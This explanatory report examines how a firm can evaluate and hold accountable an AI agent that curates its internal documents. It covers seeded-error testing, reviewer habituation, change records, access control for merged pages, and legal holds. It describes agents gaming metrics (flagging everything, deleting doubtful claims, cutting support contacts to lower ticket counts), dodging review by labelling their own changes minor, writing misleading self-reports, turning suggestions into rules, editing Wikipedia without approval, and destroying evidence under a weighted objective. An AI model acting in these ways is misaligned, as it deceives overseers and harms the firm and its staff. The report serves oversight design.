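Seeded defects are errors that the firm plants in a test copy to see how many the agent finds. The firm can also use them to estimate how many real errors remain, a technique that Aurigemma and Panko trace to Mills in 1972.

Suppose the firm plants 50 errors. The agent finds 40 of them and 120 real errors, which staff confirm. If planted and real errors are equally easy to find, the agent has found 80% of both, so the total number of real errors is

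120 / (40/50) = 150

and 30 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the agent's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which puts the total between about 135 and 179.

The assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to detect matters more than the sample size. If an agent detects 80% of planted errors and finds 120 real ones, the assumption implies that 30 real errors remain. But if the agent detects only 40% of real errors, the knowledge base had 300 and 180 remain.

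The best evidence on how planted errors differ from real ones comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026). The researchers studied corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, then planted errors of the common types in other articles, for example by changing a name, date or unit. They asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was 52.0% on planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real ones.

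The firm can't use these scores to correct its estimate directly, because F1 isn't a detection rate. But if the agent's detection rate fell by the same factor, from 80% to 26%, the 120 errors it found would imply about 460 real errors. GPT-5.4 also had no outside sources to consult, whereas a curation agent can compare a page with a system of record.

Older research on spreadsheets found an even larger gap. In one earlier test, the two best checking tools caught at least 80% of 17 planted errors, although in another, 11 tools averaged 27%. Aurigemma and Panko had five people run two tools on spreadsheets with 97 natural errors. The tools usefully flagged an error in five of 970 chances. Most of the natural errors were mistakes in reasoning, which left nothing odd in the cell for a tool to detect.

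Aurigemma and Panko also report a contrary result from Powell, Baker and Lawson, in which automated tools found most of the known errors in 50 real business spreadsheets. But people spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, so they and the tools may have missed many of the same errors.

Planted errors can be hard to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 408 versions of a program, each with one planted error. Some of these errors were very hard to find and others were easy, as was also true of the programs' original errors. The difficulty is in planting the right mixture of hard and easy errors.

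One way to do this is to put back mistakes that document owners have since corrected. The firm should also estimate each kind of error separately. The totals in this table are the same as before, but the estimate is 171 instead of 150.

| Kind of error | Planted | Planted errors found | Real errors found | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or name | 30 | 29 | 60 | 62 |
| Missing exception | 20 | 11 | 60 | 109 |

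Old corrections still leave out errors that nobody has ever noticed, which may be the hardest to find.

To catch an agent that flags everything, the firm should add 50 passages that are correct but look wrong, such as the €60 Swiss meal allowance or a recovery step that restarts servers in an unusual order. They serve the same purpose as the correct answers in the test with replaced internet standards. A simple score is the share of errors the agent finds minus the share of these correct passages it flags.

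| Agent | Planted errors found | Odd passages flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags almost nothing | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Checks each passage | 80% | 10% | 70 |

The agent must not be able to recognise the planted passages from their edit dates. It may also find a planted error easily if another page still has the correct value. *MemDoctor* (2026) shows why the firm should plant some errors that no other page corrects. It planted errors in an AI agent's memory and traced their effect on the agent's answers. Distorted facts raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when there was no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer.

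### When an agent keeps reading its own writing

A test run right after one round of edits can miss errors that spread later. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistake in an agent's notes affects its later work, and how the agent then repeats the mistake in new notes based on that work.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which a model answered a question using eight records drawn at random from a store, then added its answer as a new record. The model repeated this 150 times without removing any records. In the main test, nine of the ten starting records were false.

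The stores seldom ended up with a balanced mixture. Of 220 runs across five models, 173 ended mostly false, and most of the rest ended mostly true. In each of two runs with the same model, seven of the first eight records it read were false. It wrote the true answer anyway in one run, and the store ended up 7% false, but it copied the false answer in the other, and the store ended up 99% false. An average would describe almost none of these runs, so a company that tests an agent over many rounds should report every run.

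Chen and colleagues also examined what a falling accuracy score means. They built stores in which 90% of the records were false and had four models answer each question eight times, with a new random selection of records each time. A single answer was right 13% to 23% of the time, but at least one of the eight was right for 63% to 75% of the questions. They conclude that the falling score measures a loss of determinism rather than information, because the store still holds the truth but the system no longer settles on one answer. They write the score as C · s, where C is the share of questions the system can answer at all and s is how consistently it commits to one version.

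The store never deletes anything, so the information survives, but an employee who asks once still gets a wrong answer about four times in five. Repeating a question can therefore help the firm tell whether documents conflict or a fact is missing. But Chen and colleagues claim the result only for stores that keep everything, and a curation agent that merges and deletes pages can cause both problems at once. The firm therefore also has to check directly whether the correct fact is still in the documents.

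They also found that admitting new records only if they agreed with the majority made mostly false stores worse, which is another reason not to treat agreement with existing pages as a sign of quality. Adding 15 correct records early worked better than adding them late. In a small test, 20% of runs ended mostly false with early corrections, 40% with late ones and 47% with none. A larger test gave the same ranking. This is a reason to audit a new agent heavily in its first weeks instead of spreading the same effort over the year.

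Chen and colleagues used invented facts and 36 real ones in their experiments, and they make no claim about how often this happens in deployed systems. Among stores that started out mostly true, replacing random retrieval with similarity search cut the share that ended mostly false from 53% to 3%.

### Measures that check each other

The firm can pair measures so that any shortcut improving one worsens the other. *KEEPER* (2026), a method for training agents' memory, measures both how long errors persist and how many valid facts survive.

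| Shortcut | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Delete doubtful claims | Accuracy | Coverage of required facts |
| Flag every passage | Planted errors found | Odd but correct passages left alone |
| Write a page for every likely question | Test questions answered | Duplicates and cost per answer |
| Edit only easy pages | Share of edits that are correct | Errors found on random pages |

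Averaging the two measures would undo much of the benefit of pairing them. If the agent deletes the VPN guide's 3 wrong claims along with one of its 17 correct ones, accuracy rises from 85% to 100% while coverage falls from 85% to 80%. The average rises by five points even though the guide has lost a true fact. The firm should instead set a minimum for each measure, though the pair would still protect only against shortcuts that someone thought of.

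### Waiting for the results

Outcomes measured months later are harder to fake with good formatting. The firm could count the support tickets, wrong reimbursements and requests to restore archived pages in the six months after the agent's edits. To separate the agent's effect from other changes, the firm can let the agent maintain a random half of the topics and compare them with the rest.

The results are slow and noisy. The firm may have replaced the agent's model by the time they arrive. If the half of the topics without the agent produces 100 tickets and the half with it produces 80, the difference could still be chance. An agent that knows about the measure could also lower the number of tickets by removing the support team's address from its pages. Six months may pass without anyone using the recovery procedure, so drills have to test it.

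An evaluation's design cannot determine which outcomes matter to the firm. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that ten software defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, so a simple count of defects is misleading. Counting the people affected would fix that, but it would give the recovery procedure almost no weight. Someone at the firm still has to decide how many wrong meal allowances are as bad as one missing recovery step.

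## Who answers for a document that an agent has rewritten?

Suppose the example firm pays a supplier late because its purchasing guide requires a second approval for any purchase over €500, and nobody there remembers deciding on that rule. The page's history shows only "last edited by Karim", but a full account would include several people and four separate facts.

| | What it means | In this case |
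|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Who wrote the words | Daniel wrote the guide in 2023, and the curation agent rewrote two paragraphs in September |
| Ownership | Who answers for the content | Ines, the head of purchasing |
| Approval | Who accepted the change | Karim, on the documentation team |
| Provenance | What evidence the change rests on | The minutes of a meeting |

The "last edited by" field records none of the four. It credits Karim with words he didn't write and directs readers' questions to him, though he has no say over purchasing rules. It doesn't show that he was approving a proposal, or that the proposal came from meeting minutes. If a colleague fixes a comma tomorrow, their name will replace his.

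The firm can't rely on people to remember who wrote what. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites research in which people later misremembered whether ideas and text came from them or from an AI, especially when they had mixed the two. Writing style is also unreliable evidence because, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains, human prose can resemble a model's, and people can revise AI text until it looks like ordinary writing. That paper recommends preserving evidence while the work is under way.

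*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of peer reviews, splits authorship further by separating the person or model that worded a sentence from the one that supplied its insight. If the agent only rephrases Daniel's rules, they are still his.

A page may need more than one owner, especially after a merge. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* proposes owners for individual rules. For example, the purchasing department might own the rules for matching invoices, and the finance department the rules for payments. The paper leaves open how to divide responsibility in a large organisation.

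### Showing what changed apart from how the text changed

Karim probably saw the old and new text side by side. When an agent rewrites a whole paragraph, that comparison marks nearly every word as changed, so the one new rule is easy to miss.

Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, propose a way to show the two kinds of change separately. Their system adds information from new sources to an existing document in five steps:

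1. A language model splits the document and the sources into claims.
2. It labels each source claim as covered by the document, in conflict with it, or absent from it.
3. It drops claims that are covered or irrelevant and flags the conflicts.
4. It routes each remaining claim to a section, or proposes a new section.
5. It rewrites only the sections that receive claims.

The reviewer gets a list of the claims to add, with the conflicts, and a separate comparison of the old and new text. For the purchasing guide, the list would have included the line "Purchases over €500 need a second approval", which Karim could have questioned without studying the new wording.

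Martin and Van Durme tested the method by adding facts from non-English editions of Wikipedia to English articles. They compared it with rewriting each section directly from the source text, and with rewriting it from source claims without first comparing or filtering them. The accuracy figures are averages across seven language models that answered questions using each version of the article.

| | Original article | Rewritten from source text | Rewritten from unfiltered claims | Knowledge Pull Request |
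|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new claims added | – | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.891 |
| Share of original claims kept | – | 0.946 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Share of claims that the sources support | – | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.878 |
| Accuracy on newly covered questions | 29.5% | 48.4% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy on questions about the original text | 92.0% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Separate edits to approve | – | 14.7 | 25.3 | 11.2 |

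Working with claims helped, and filtering them helped further. The questions may favour this approach somewhat, because Martin and Van Durme generated them from extracted claims.

The fall from 92.0% to 87.7% on questions about the original text is a warning for companies. The method left 97.3% of the original text untouched, yet about one original claim in 20 was missing afterwards. Part of the fall may have occurred because the articles more than doubled in length and the models overlooked answers that were still there. As with merges, a company should check that every valid claim remains after a rewrite.

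On 100 especially hard questions about facts from the other editions, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62 correctly using the revised articles and 38 using web search. The facts were public, but searches in English seldom found them, and translating the questions raised the web search score only to 41.

A second test updated research reports as new sources arrived. When the new sources contradicted the old report, they supported 81.1% of the claims in the Knowledge Pull Request version and 66.6% in the version rewritten from source text. But the advantage for reviewers disappeared. Across the whole test, Knowledge Pull Request produced 20.5 separate edits per report, compared with 12.5 for rewriting from source text, and made the reports nearly five times as long.

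No human reviewer took part in either test, so the results don't show whether the list of claims helps people make better decisions. Martin and Van Durme say studies still need to test whether the list makes editors faster and more accurate than a text comparison does. Their system withheld every conflicting claim instead of resolving the conflict. At the example firm, the new meal allowance conflicts with the old one, so the update would wait until someone approved it.

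### How a suggestion becomes a rule

The minutes behind the purchasing guide read: "Lena suggested a second approval for purchases over €500. To discuss in October." The agent turned this suggestion into a rule: "Purchases over €500 need a second approval." A list of claims would have shown Karim the new rule, but not that Lena had only suggested it.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call "authority collapse" in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. An agent condenses its records into lasting notes and keeps a claim, but loses the source or doubt that limited how anyone should use it. The claim may still be true. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" might come from the user or from someone else's unconfirmed report, and only the first justifies changing the user's profile.

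Their benchmark starts from 50 customer-service conversations in air travel, retail and telecommunications. It adds seven kinds of claim to each, such as an assistant's suggestion that an agent might record as the user's decision. Each of the 350 cases has two versions with the same claim and later task. The user states the claim directly in one version, while in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the task, and the user never adopts it.

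Zhan and colleagues tested seven language models with seven sets of instructions for writing notes. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model gave some claims more authority than their source allowed. The other combination avoided this error only because it kept none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and gave 17.8% too much authority, so about two thirds of the claims they kept had lost their limits.

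A low rate of upgrades can mislead for the same reason. GPT-5.5 upgraded only 5.2% of the claims, but it kept only 11.2% of them in any form. In another test, instructions to keep the claim raised the upgrade rate from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement reduced it to 9.9%. A company usually wants its curation agent to keep information, so 55.8% is a better guide to the risk than the average across the original combinations.

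The next test measured what happens when an agent acts on such a note. The table shows how often seven models took an action that the claim's source didn't authorise, and how often they completed the same action when the user had authorised it.

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
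| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the models acted about equally often whether or not they had authority. The general warning made them act less often either way, so it didn't help them distinguish the two cases. Naming the source in the sentence helped a little, but a separate label worked much better.

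The labels in that table were correct by design. Zhan and colleagues also ran a complete system in which a language model identified each claim's source and a fixed rule assigned the label based on that source. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and completed tasks rose from 139 to 140. On the 70 cases set aside for the final test, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to none.

Labelling will be harder for company documents than in the benchmark, where only the user's own statements can authorise an action. At the example firm, Lena and Ines are both employees, but only Ines can set a purchasing rule, and even some of her statements are just suggestions. The firm has to define who can decide what, and label each claim as, say, "decided", "reported" or "suggested". Software can then stop the agent from adding a "suggested" claim to a guide as a rule.

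The same approach should protect a rule's scope. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* describes a small test with invented purchasing policies, in which the software gave one extracted rule too broad a scope. An agent that followed that rule sometimes refused purchases that the policies allowed.

### What a change record should contain

A good change record would have let Ines trace the mistake in a minute.

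| Field | Entry for the purchasing guide |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Curation agent 4.2, with the versions of its model and standing instructions; run by the documentation team |
| Instruction | "Update the guide from the September minutes", from Karim |
| Sources | Minutes of 12 September, item 4, saved copy; status "suggested" |
| Claims changed | Added: purchases over €500 need a second approval. Removed: none |
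| Approver | Karim, 15 September; saw the new text but not the minutes |
| Way to undo | Restore version 17, then correct two pages that repeat the rule |

PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, can organise much of this. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) describes it as the most important general framework for provenance. PROV describes entities, activities and agents. Here the minutes and both versions of the guide are entities, the rewrite is an activity, and Karim and the curation agent are both "agents" in PROV's sense. *Who Asked for This?* adds the link between an instruction and its result by storing each request's purpose, the passage it concerns, and the text before and after.

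Regulated industries have long had to keep such records. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, known as Part 11, requires time-stamped audit trails in which a change doesn't hide the earlier entry. Signed records must also show what each signature means, such as authorship, review, approval or responsibility. The example firm could do the same by having Karim sign as "approver" and Ines as "owner".

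*Who Wrote This?* points out that a valid signature on a record doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. If the curation agent fills in its own record, it may omit a source or give a plausible reason that played no part in the edit. Ordinary software should therefore log which files the agent opened and what it changed, and the record should mark the agent's explanation as unverified.

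The record also shouldn't depend on people disclosing their use of AI. LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) reports that the Fedora software project requires disclosure when a significant part of a contribution is unchanged AI output. A threshold based on the amount of text would miss a single wrong digit in the VPN guide. According to Ubuntu Server Gazette's *Our AI policy for documentation*, open-source projects can't enforce even a complete ban on AI. A company controls its own systems, so it can log every edit automatically.

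### Wikipedia's rules for bots and AI text

Wikipedia has had to assign responsibility for automated edits since its first bots appeared in 2002. As of May 2024, its bot policy made the person who ran a bot responsible for its edits and for repairing any damage. Each bot needed its own clearly named account and separate approval for each task, usually after a supervised trial. If someone else directed an edit, the edit had to identify that person, typically in its summary.

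The policy also requires bots to work slowly enough for people to review their edits, and they should not normally exceed 20 edits a minute. Bots may not make unsupervised changes that depend on context, including corrections to spelling and punctuation, unless the operator can rule out false positives or the community accepts the risk. Cosmetic edits, such as tidying a page's code without changing what readers see, usually have to accompany a substantive edit because on their own they waste reviewers' time.

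In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors extended their ban on using language models to generate new articles from scratch to also cover rewriting existing ones, according to Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use models to translate articles and to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, as long as they review those corrections. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the rule's warning that a model can change a text's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it.

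Wikipedia's rule followed a rise in reports about AI text that was overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. A company deals with fewer strangers and can require a log of every edit, so it has less reason for a ban. It could still copy the principle that whoever operates an agent answers for the agent's edits.

The case of TomWikiAssist shows why that principle is useful. This AI agent edited Wikipedia for weeks until editors blocked it for running without approval. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that, by the agent's account, its owner told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. The bot policy holds the operator responsible whether or not that account is accurate, so nobody has to establish who chose the articles.

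### Does human approval secure accountability?

Karim's name in the record proves that he accepted the change, but he may have done so without checking it. Reviewers seem to check less as they gain experience with AI agents.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their detailed comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

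Approval may have risen because the agents' code improved, since all four main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but better AI code would produce that pattern too. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against better code as the explanation. Proposals also didn't get shorter.

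How long a proposal waits for review is a poor measure of how carefully it is reviewed. The median wait rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because proposals spent longer in a queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking instead at how long the review itself takes. Two warning signs are that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and that complex changes take no longer to review than simple ones.

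Too many approval requests can lead people to stop reviewing changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Reported incidents can't establish how often review fails in ordinary use, but these show that an approval screen should state the effect of a change, such as the claims it adds or removes.

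*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any failure reveals it. The firm can test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, blocked from publication. If reviewers approve seven out of ten of these, their approval is weak evidence that the other changes are correct. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

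### Which changes should people check first?

The firm can approve changes by risk level, check a random sample or delay publication. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes a week, of which 100 affect important rules or critical documents. Suppose also that 2% of these 100 changes are harmful, as are 2% of the other 900. A harmful change costs €5,000 if it affects an important rule or critical document and €100 otherwise, so the expected weekly loss without review is €11,800.

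Reviewers have 20 hours a week. If they spend ten minutes on each change, they can check 120 changes and catch 80% of the harmful ones. If they check all 1,000, they have just over a minute for each and catch perhaps 20%.

| Method | Expected weekly loss |
|---|---|
| No review | €11,800 |
| Hurried approval of all 1,000 | €9,440 |
| Careful review of 120 at random | €10,670 |
| Careful review of the 100 important changes and 20 others | €3,770 |

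Approval by risk level works best here because a few changes account for most of the possible harm, but it depends on sorting the changes correctly. If a quarter of the important ones end up in the wrong group, the loss rises by about €2,000. The agent shouldn't assign the risk level itself, because it could avoid review by calling a change minor. Fixed rules are safer, such as treating any change to an amount, a deadline or a required approval as important. The firm can refine these rules by comparing the cost of a review with the expected cost of a mistake, as described earlier.

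Random sampling is the only one of these methods that measures how often the agent's unreviewed changes are wrong, so the 20 other checks in the last row should be random, even though random checks prevent little harm. If they find many harmful changes, the firm should tighten its rules or limit the agent to the number of proposals reviewers can handle.

Delayed publication gives owners time to object before anyone relies on a change, but it only helps if they review the change. It also keeps outdated text in place longer. If the VPN server's address changes four times a year, a three-day delay would leave the old address in the VPN guide for 12 days a year. A delay therefore suits merges and rewording, where waiting does little harm, better than urgent corrections that software can confirm from the network settings.

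Ines owns the purchasing guide, so she has to correct the rule. The documentation team runs the agent, so it has to search for other suggestions that the agent turned into rules and repair those pages. Karim answers for accepting the change, but only for what he could see and had time to check. If the screen hid the meeting minutes and he had 60 seconds per change, blaming him would not make the firm less likely to publish another invented rule.

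## What if legal, security, authors and users want different things?

Ines can correct the purchasing guide alone, but the expenses policy is harder to correct. The finance team wrote it, the lawyers may need an old version as evidence, and HR may want to hide part of another version, so an edit that helps one team can harm the others.

| Party | What it wants | Why | What it can easily count |
|---|---|---|---|
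| Legal | Some records kept, others destroyed on time | Courts and regulators can penalise either mistake | Documents past their disposal date |
| Security | Few readers and few copies | Every extra copy is another place for a leak | Copies, pages open to all staff |
| Authors | Their meaning and exceptions kept | They answer for the rule | Very little |
| Users | Short, current answers | They have other work to do | Successful searches |
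| Those who pay | Lower cost | The budget is limited | Computing, storage and review hours |

### Records to keep and data to erase

A legal hold is an instruction to stop changing or destroying material that may matter in a lawsuit. It overrides the company's normal deletion schedule until the lawyers lift it.

US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can impose the harshest measures, such as presuming that the lost information was unfavourable, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it. The rule has had this form since 2015.

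Suppose a former employee of the example firm's US office sues over unpaid expenses, and a curation agent then deletes last year's expenses policy as a near-duplicate. The old policy differs from the current one only in the amount the firm owed at the time. Even an exact copy can matter, because its folder may show which team had the rule. A merge can also overwrite the old wording, and a new label can replace the date that shows when someone last changed the page.

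The deletion would probably not count as intentional, but the firm would still have to explain why its agent was able to delete the page. Software should therefore lock pages on hold so that the agent can't change them, regardless of its instructions. Lawyers often define a hold by subject, such as "all records about travel expenses in 2025", and someone has to turn that into a list of pages. Until that list is complete, the lock should also cover pages whose status is unknown.

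Data protection law, by contrast, limits what a company may keep. Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, requires a company to keep personal data accurate, limit them to what it needs, and store them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The company must also protect the data against accidental loss, so an agent can breach Article 5 by deleting too much as well as by never deleting.

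Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have a company erase their data without undue delay on certain grounds, for instance when the company no longer needs the data. The right doesn't apply to the extent that the company needs the data for legal claims, or to meet a legal obligation under EU or member state law. A duty to preserve evidence for an American court is not such an obligation, so the company would have to rely on the exception for legal claims. That exception covers only what the claim requires, so it may justify keeping the old expenses policy, but not every file about the employees the policy names.

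Erasure also conflicts with some good curation habits. Keeping the unedited originals of merged pages and recording old text in change records can preserve a sentence the firm has promised to erase. The sentence may also survive in the search index or a generated summary. The firm needs a list of these places before the first erasure request arrives, and change records should point to sensitive text instead of quoting it.

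### How a merge can widen access

An agent that maintains a whole knowledge base usually has permission to read pages that most employees can't open. If it merges a restricted page into an open one, everyone with access to the merged page can read the restricted text. The permission check on the original page doesn't prevent this, because the agent was allowed to read that page.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a simple principle. A model should write a text only from material that everyone who receives the text may see. When several people share a document, the software should check the permissions of all its readers before the model draws on other files. For a merged page p with sources s₁ to sₖ, and R for the set of people who can read a page, this means

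R(p) ⊆ R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₖ)

Suppose all 800 employees of the example firm can read the current expenses policy, and six people in HR and payroll can read a version that names an employee's medical exception. At most those six people may read a page that draws on both, so merging the two would hide the policy from nearly everyone who needs it. Permissions also change and can be wrong to begin with, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. The firm should therefore record the sources of each page and recheck who may read it whenever someone's access changes.

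Bhatt and colleagues prefer exact permission checks to filters that are usually right. They work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on their approach, but other evidence supports their preference. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, cites a test in which permission checks inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, though zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. The filters did much worse. One confidentiality filter caught only 74% of cases when the question didn't name the project, and *ARBITER* (2025) describes a language-model filter that enforced access rules with 85% accuracy on invented roles. Its developers say it isn't ready for deployment.

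Exact checks need correct labels. According to the survey, some defences weakened when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the documents' metadata. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, adds that employees often put sensitive details into documents without realising that a search system will index them. If the author saved such a document in an open folder, its permission label won't protect those details.

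That kind of mistake is the main cause of what vendors call oversharing. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* explains that the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot uses each employee's existing permissions and gives nobody new access. But sensitive HR files on a site open to all staff may go unnoticed for years when people have to browse to find them, then appear as soon as someone asks the assistant a related question.

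Software faults can have a similar effect. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails from people's sent and draft folders despite confidentiality labels that should have blocked it. Microsoft identified the bug in January 2026 and began releasing a fix in February. According to DIGIT, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Still, a label protects a document only if every program that reads the document enforces it.

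Figures on how often oversharing happens come from companies that sell products to prevent it:

- Concentric AI found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025). Many of those records may have gone to people with every right to see them.
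- In a ShareGate survey, nearly one in three organisations that use AI in Microsoft 365 reported that it had exposed sensitive data, although 93% of IT leaders considered their controls ready (HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*).
- CoreView's *66 percent of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) measures worry rather than exposure. Two thirds of the companies surveyed had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears about confidential files.

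None of these figures includes leaks through merged pages, and there seems to be no independent measurement of them. Concentric AI also found that duplicate and outdated files make oversharing worse, so careful curation can reduce the risk as well as add to it.

### Three versions of one policy

The example firm's expenses policy involves all five parties. Version A, last year's policy, has a €40 meal allowance and is under legal hold. Version B is HR's copy, which adds that Tom in sales may travel first class because of a back condition. Version C is the current policy, with a €45 allowance.

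An agent that aims only to reduce duplicates would combine all three and delete the originals. The lawyers would lose evidence, and all 800 employees could read about Tom's back. Leaving out the sentence about Tom would solve the privacy problem, but payroll might then refuse his next ticket.

A better plan treats each version separately:

1. Version A stays exactly as it is. The search system keeps a separate list of pages to leave out of results, so nobody has to move or relabel the policy to hide it from users.
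2. HR moves Tom's exception to a restricted record and remains its owner. The lawyers first confirm that the hold doesn't cover version B. If it does, they keep a locked copy.
3. Version C becomes the only version in ordinary search. It gains one sentence: "If you need different arrangements for medical reasons, contact HR."

The added sentence leaves out the sales team because, in a team of four, "one member of the sales team has a medical exception" would reveal almost as much as Tom's name.

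Users get one short answer, and Tom keeps his exception. Security has to accept a locked copy it would rather delete, and the funders have to pay for an hour or two of work by HR and the lawyers. The lawyers must remember to lift the hold when the lawsuit ends, because the firm will then no longer have a reason to keep any personal data in version A.

### Four ways to combine the goals

A **weighted sum** gives every goal a score and a weight, and the agent maximises the total. This works for goals that people are willing to trade, such as shorter pages against lower cost, but it works badly for legal duties. Suppose the firm has 500 documents on legal hold and gives their preservation a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 for successful searches and 0.2 for cost. Deleting version A lowers the preservation score from 100% to 99.8%, which lowers the total by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points. If the deletion also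 raises the share of successful searches from 70% to 71%, it adds 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 points. The total rises, so the agent destroys evidence even though preservation has three times the weight of search.

Giving preservation a larger weight only increases the search improvement needed to justify a deletion. With weights of 0.9 for preservation and 0.1 for search, this deletion no longer raises the total score, but one that improved search by two points would.

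**Fixed constraints** rule out certain actions, and the agent optimises one goal among the actions that remain. If deletion is ruled out, for example, the agent cannot delete a document even if doing so would improve search. Each constraint must be a rule that software can check, such as "never change a locked page". "Comply with the GDPR" is unsuitable because it leaves the agent to interpret the law.

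A **strict order of priority** ranks the goals, and a lower goal counts only when plans tie on every higher one. Real plans seldom tie. Suppose one plan carries a 1.0% risk of exposing restricted text and answers 90% of questions, while another carries a 0.9% risk and answers 40%. If security ranks first, the agent must choose the second plan. Ranking legal duties first doesn't settle the expenses case, because the duty to preserve and the duty to erase are both legal duties.

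**Reserved decisions** go to a named person, whatever the agent's score. This suits rare decisions that are hard to reverse or need judgement, such as whether the exception for legal claims covers a particular file. These decisions take time, so a firm can reserve only a few.

The methods work best together. The firm can use constraints to protect the goals it won't trade off, balance its other goals in a sum, and name people to decide the cases that neither method covers.

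### A constrained objective for the example firm

Let x be a set of proposed changes. The agent chooses x to maximise

V(x) = Σⱼ nⱼ · vⱼ · [pⱼ(x) − pⱼ(0)] − c(x)

Here nⱼ is how often staff expect to do task j in a year, vⱼ is what a success is worth in euros, and pⱼ(x) and pⱼ(0) are the chances of success with and without the changes. The last term, c(x), is the yearly cost that the changes add, including review and readers' time. It is negative if they save money. The changes must also satisfy six rules:

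1. Every page that is on hold, or whose status is unknown, keeps its text, metadata and history.
2. Nobody can read a new page without permission to read all its sources.
3. Every valid claim survives with its scope, unless its owner approves the removal.
4. Critical documents stay in ordinary search.
5. The changes need no more than 20 hours of human review a week.
6. When personal data pass their disposal date, the agent tells the privacy officer within a week.

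The firm reserves four decisions for people. Only the lawyers can lift a hold, only the privacy officer can approve an erasure, only a page's owner can change what a rule means, and only the security team can give a page more readers.

Staff open a second version of the expenses policy 1,500 times a year. If they lose four minutes each time, the lost time costs €5,000 a year at €50 an hour. The table compares the possible plans but excludes any effect on the accuracy of claims.

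| Plan | Yearly value | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| Merge everything, delete the originals | €5,300 | 1 and 2 |
| Merge everything except Tom's exception, delete the originals | €5,300 | 1 and 3 |
| Treat each version separately | €4,600 | None |
| Change nothing | €0 | None |

The first two plans also save €300 in upkeep, while the third costs €400 in legal and HR time. Without the rules, the agent would destroy evidence to save the firm €700 a year. With them, the firm can see that keeping the evidence costs €700 a year, and nobody has to guess how much weight to give illegality.

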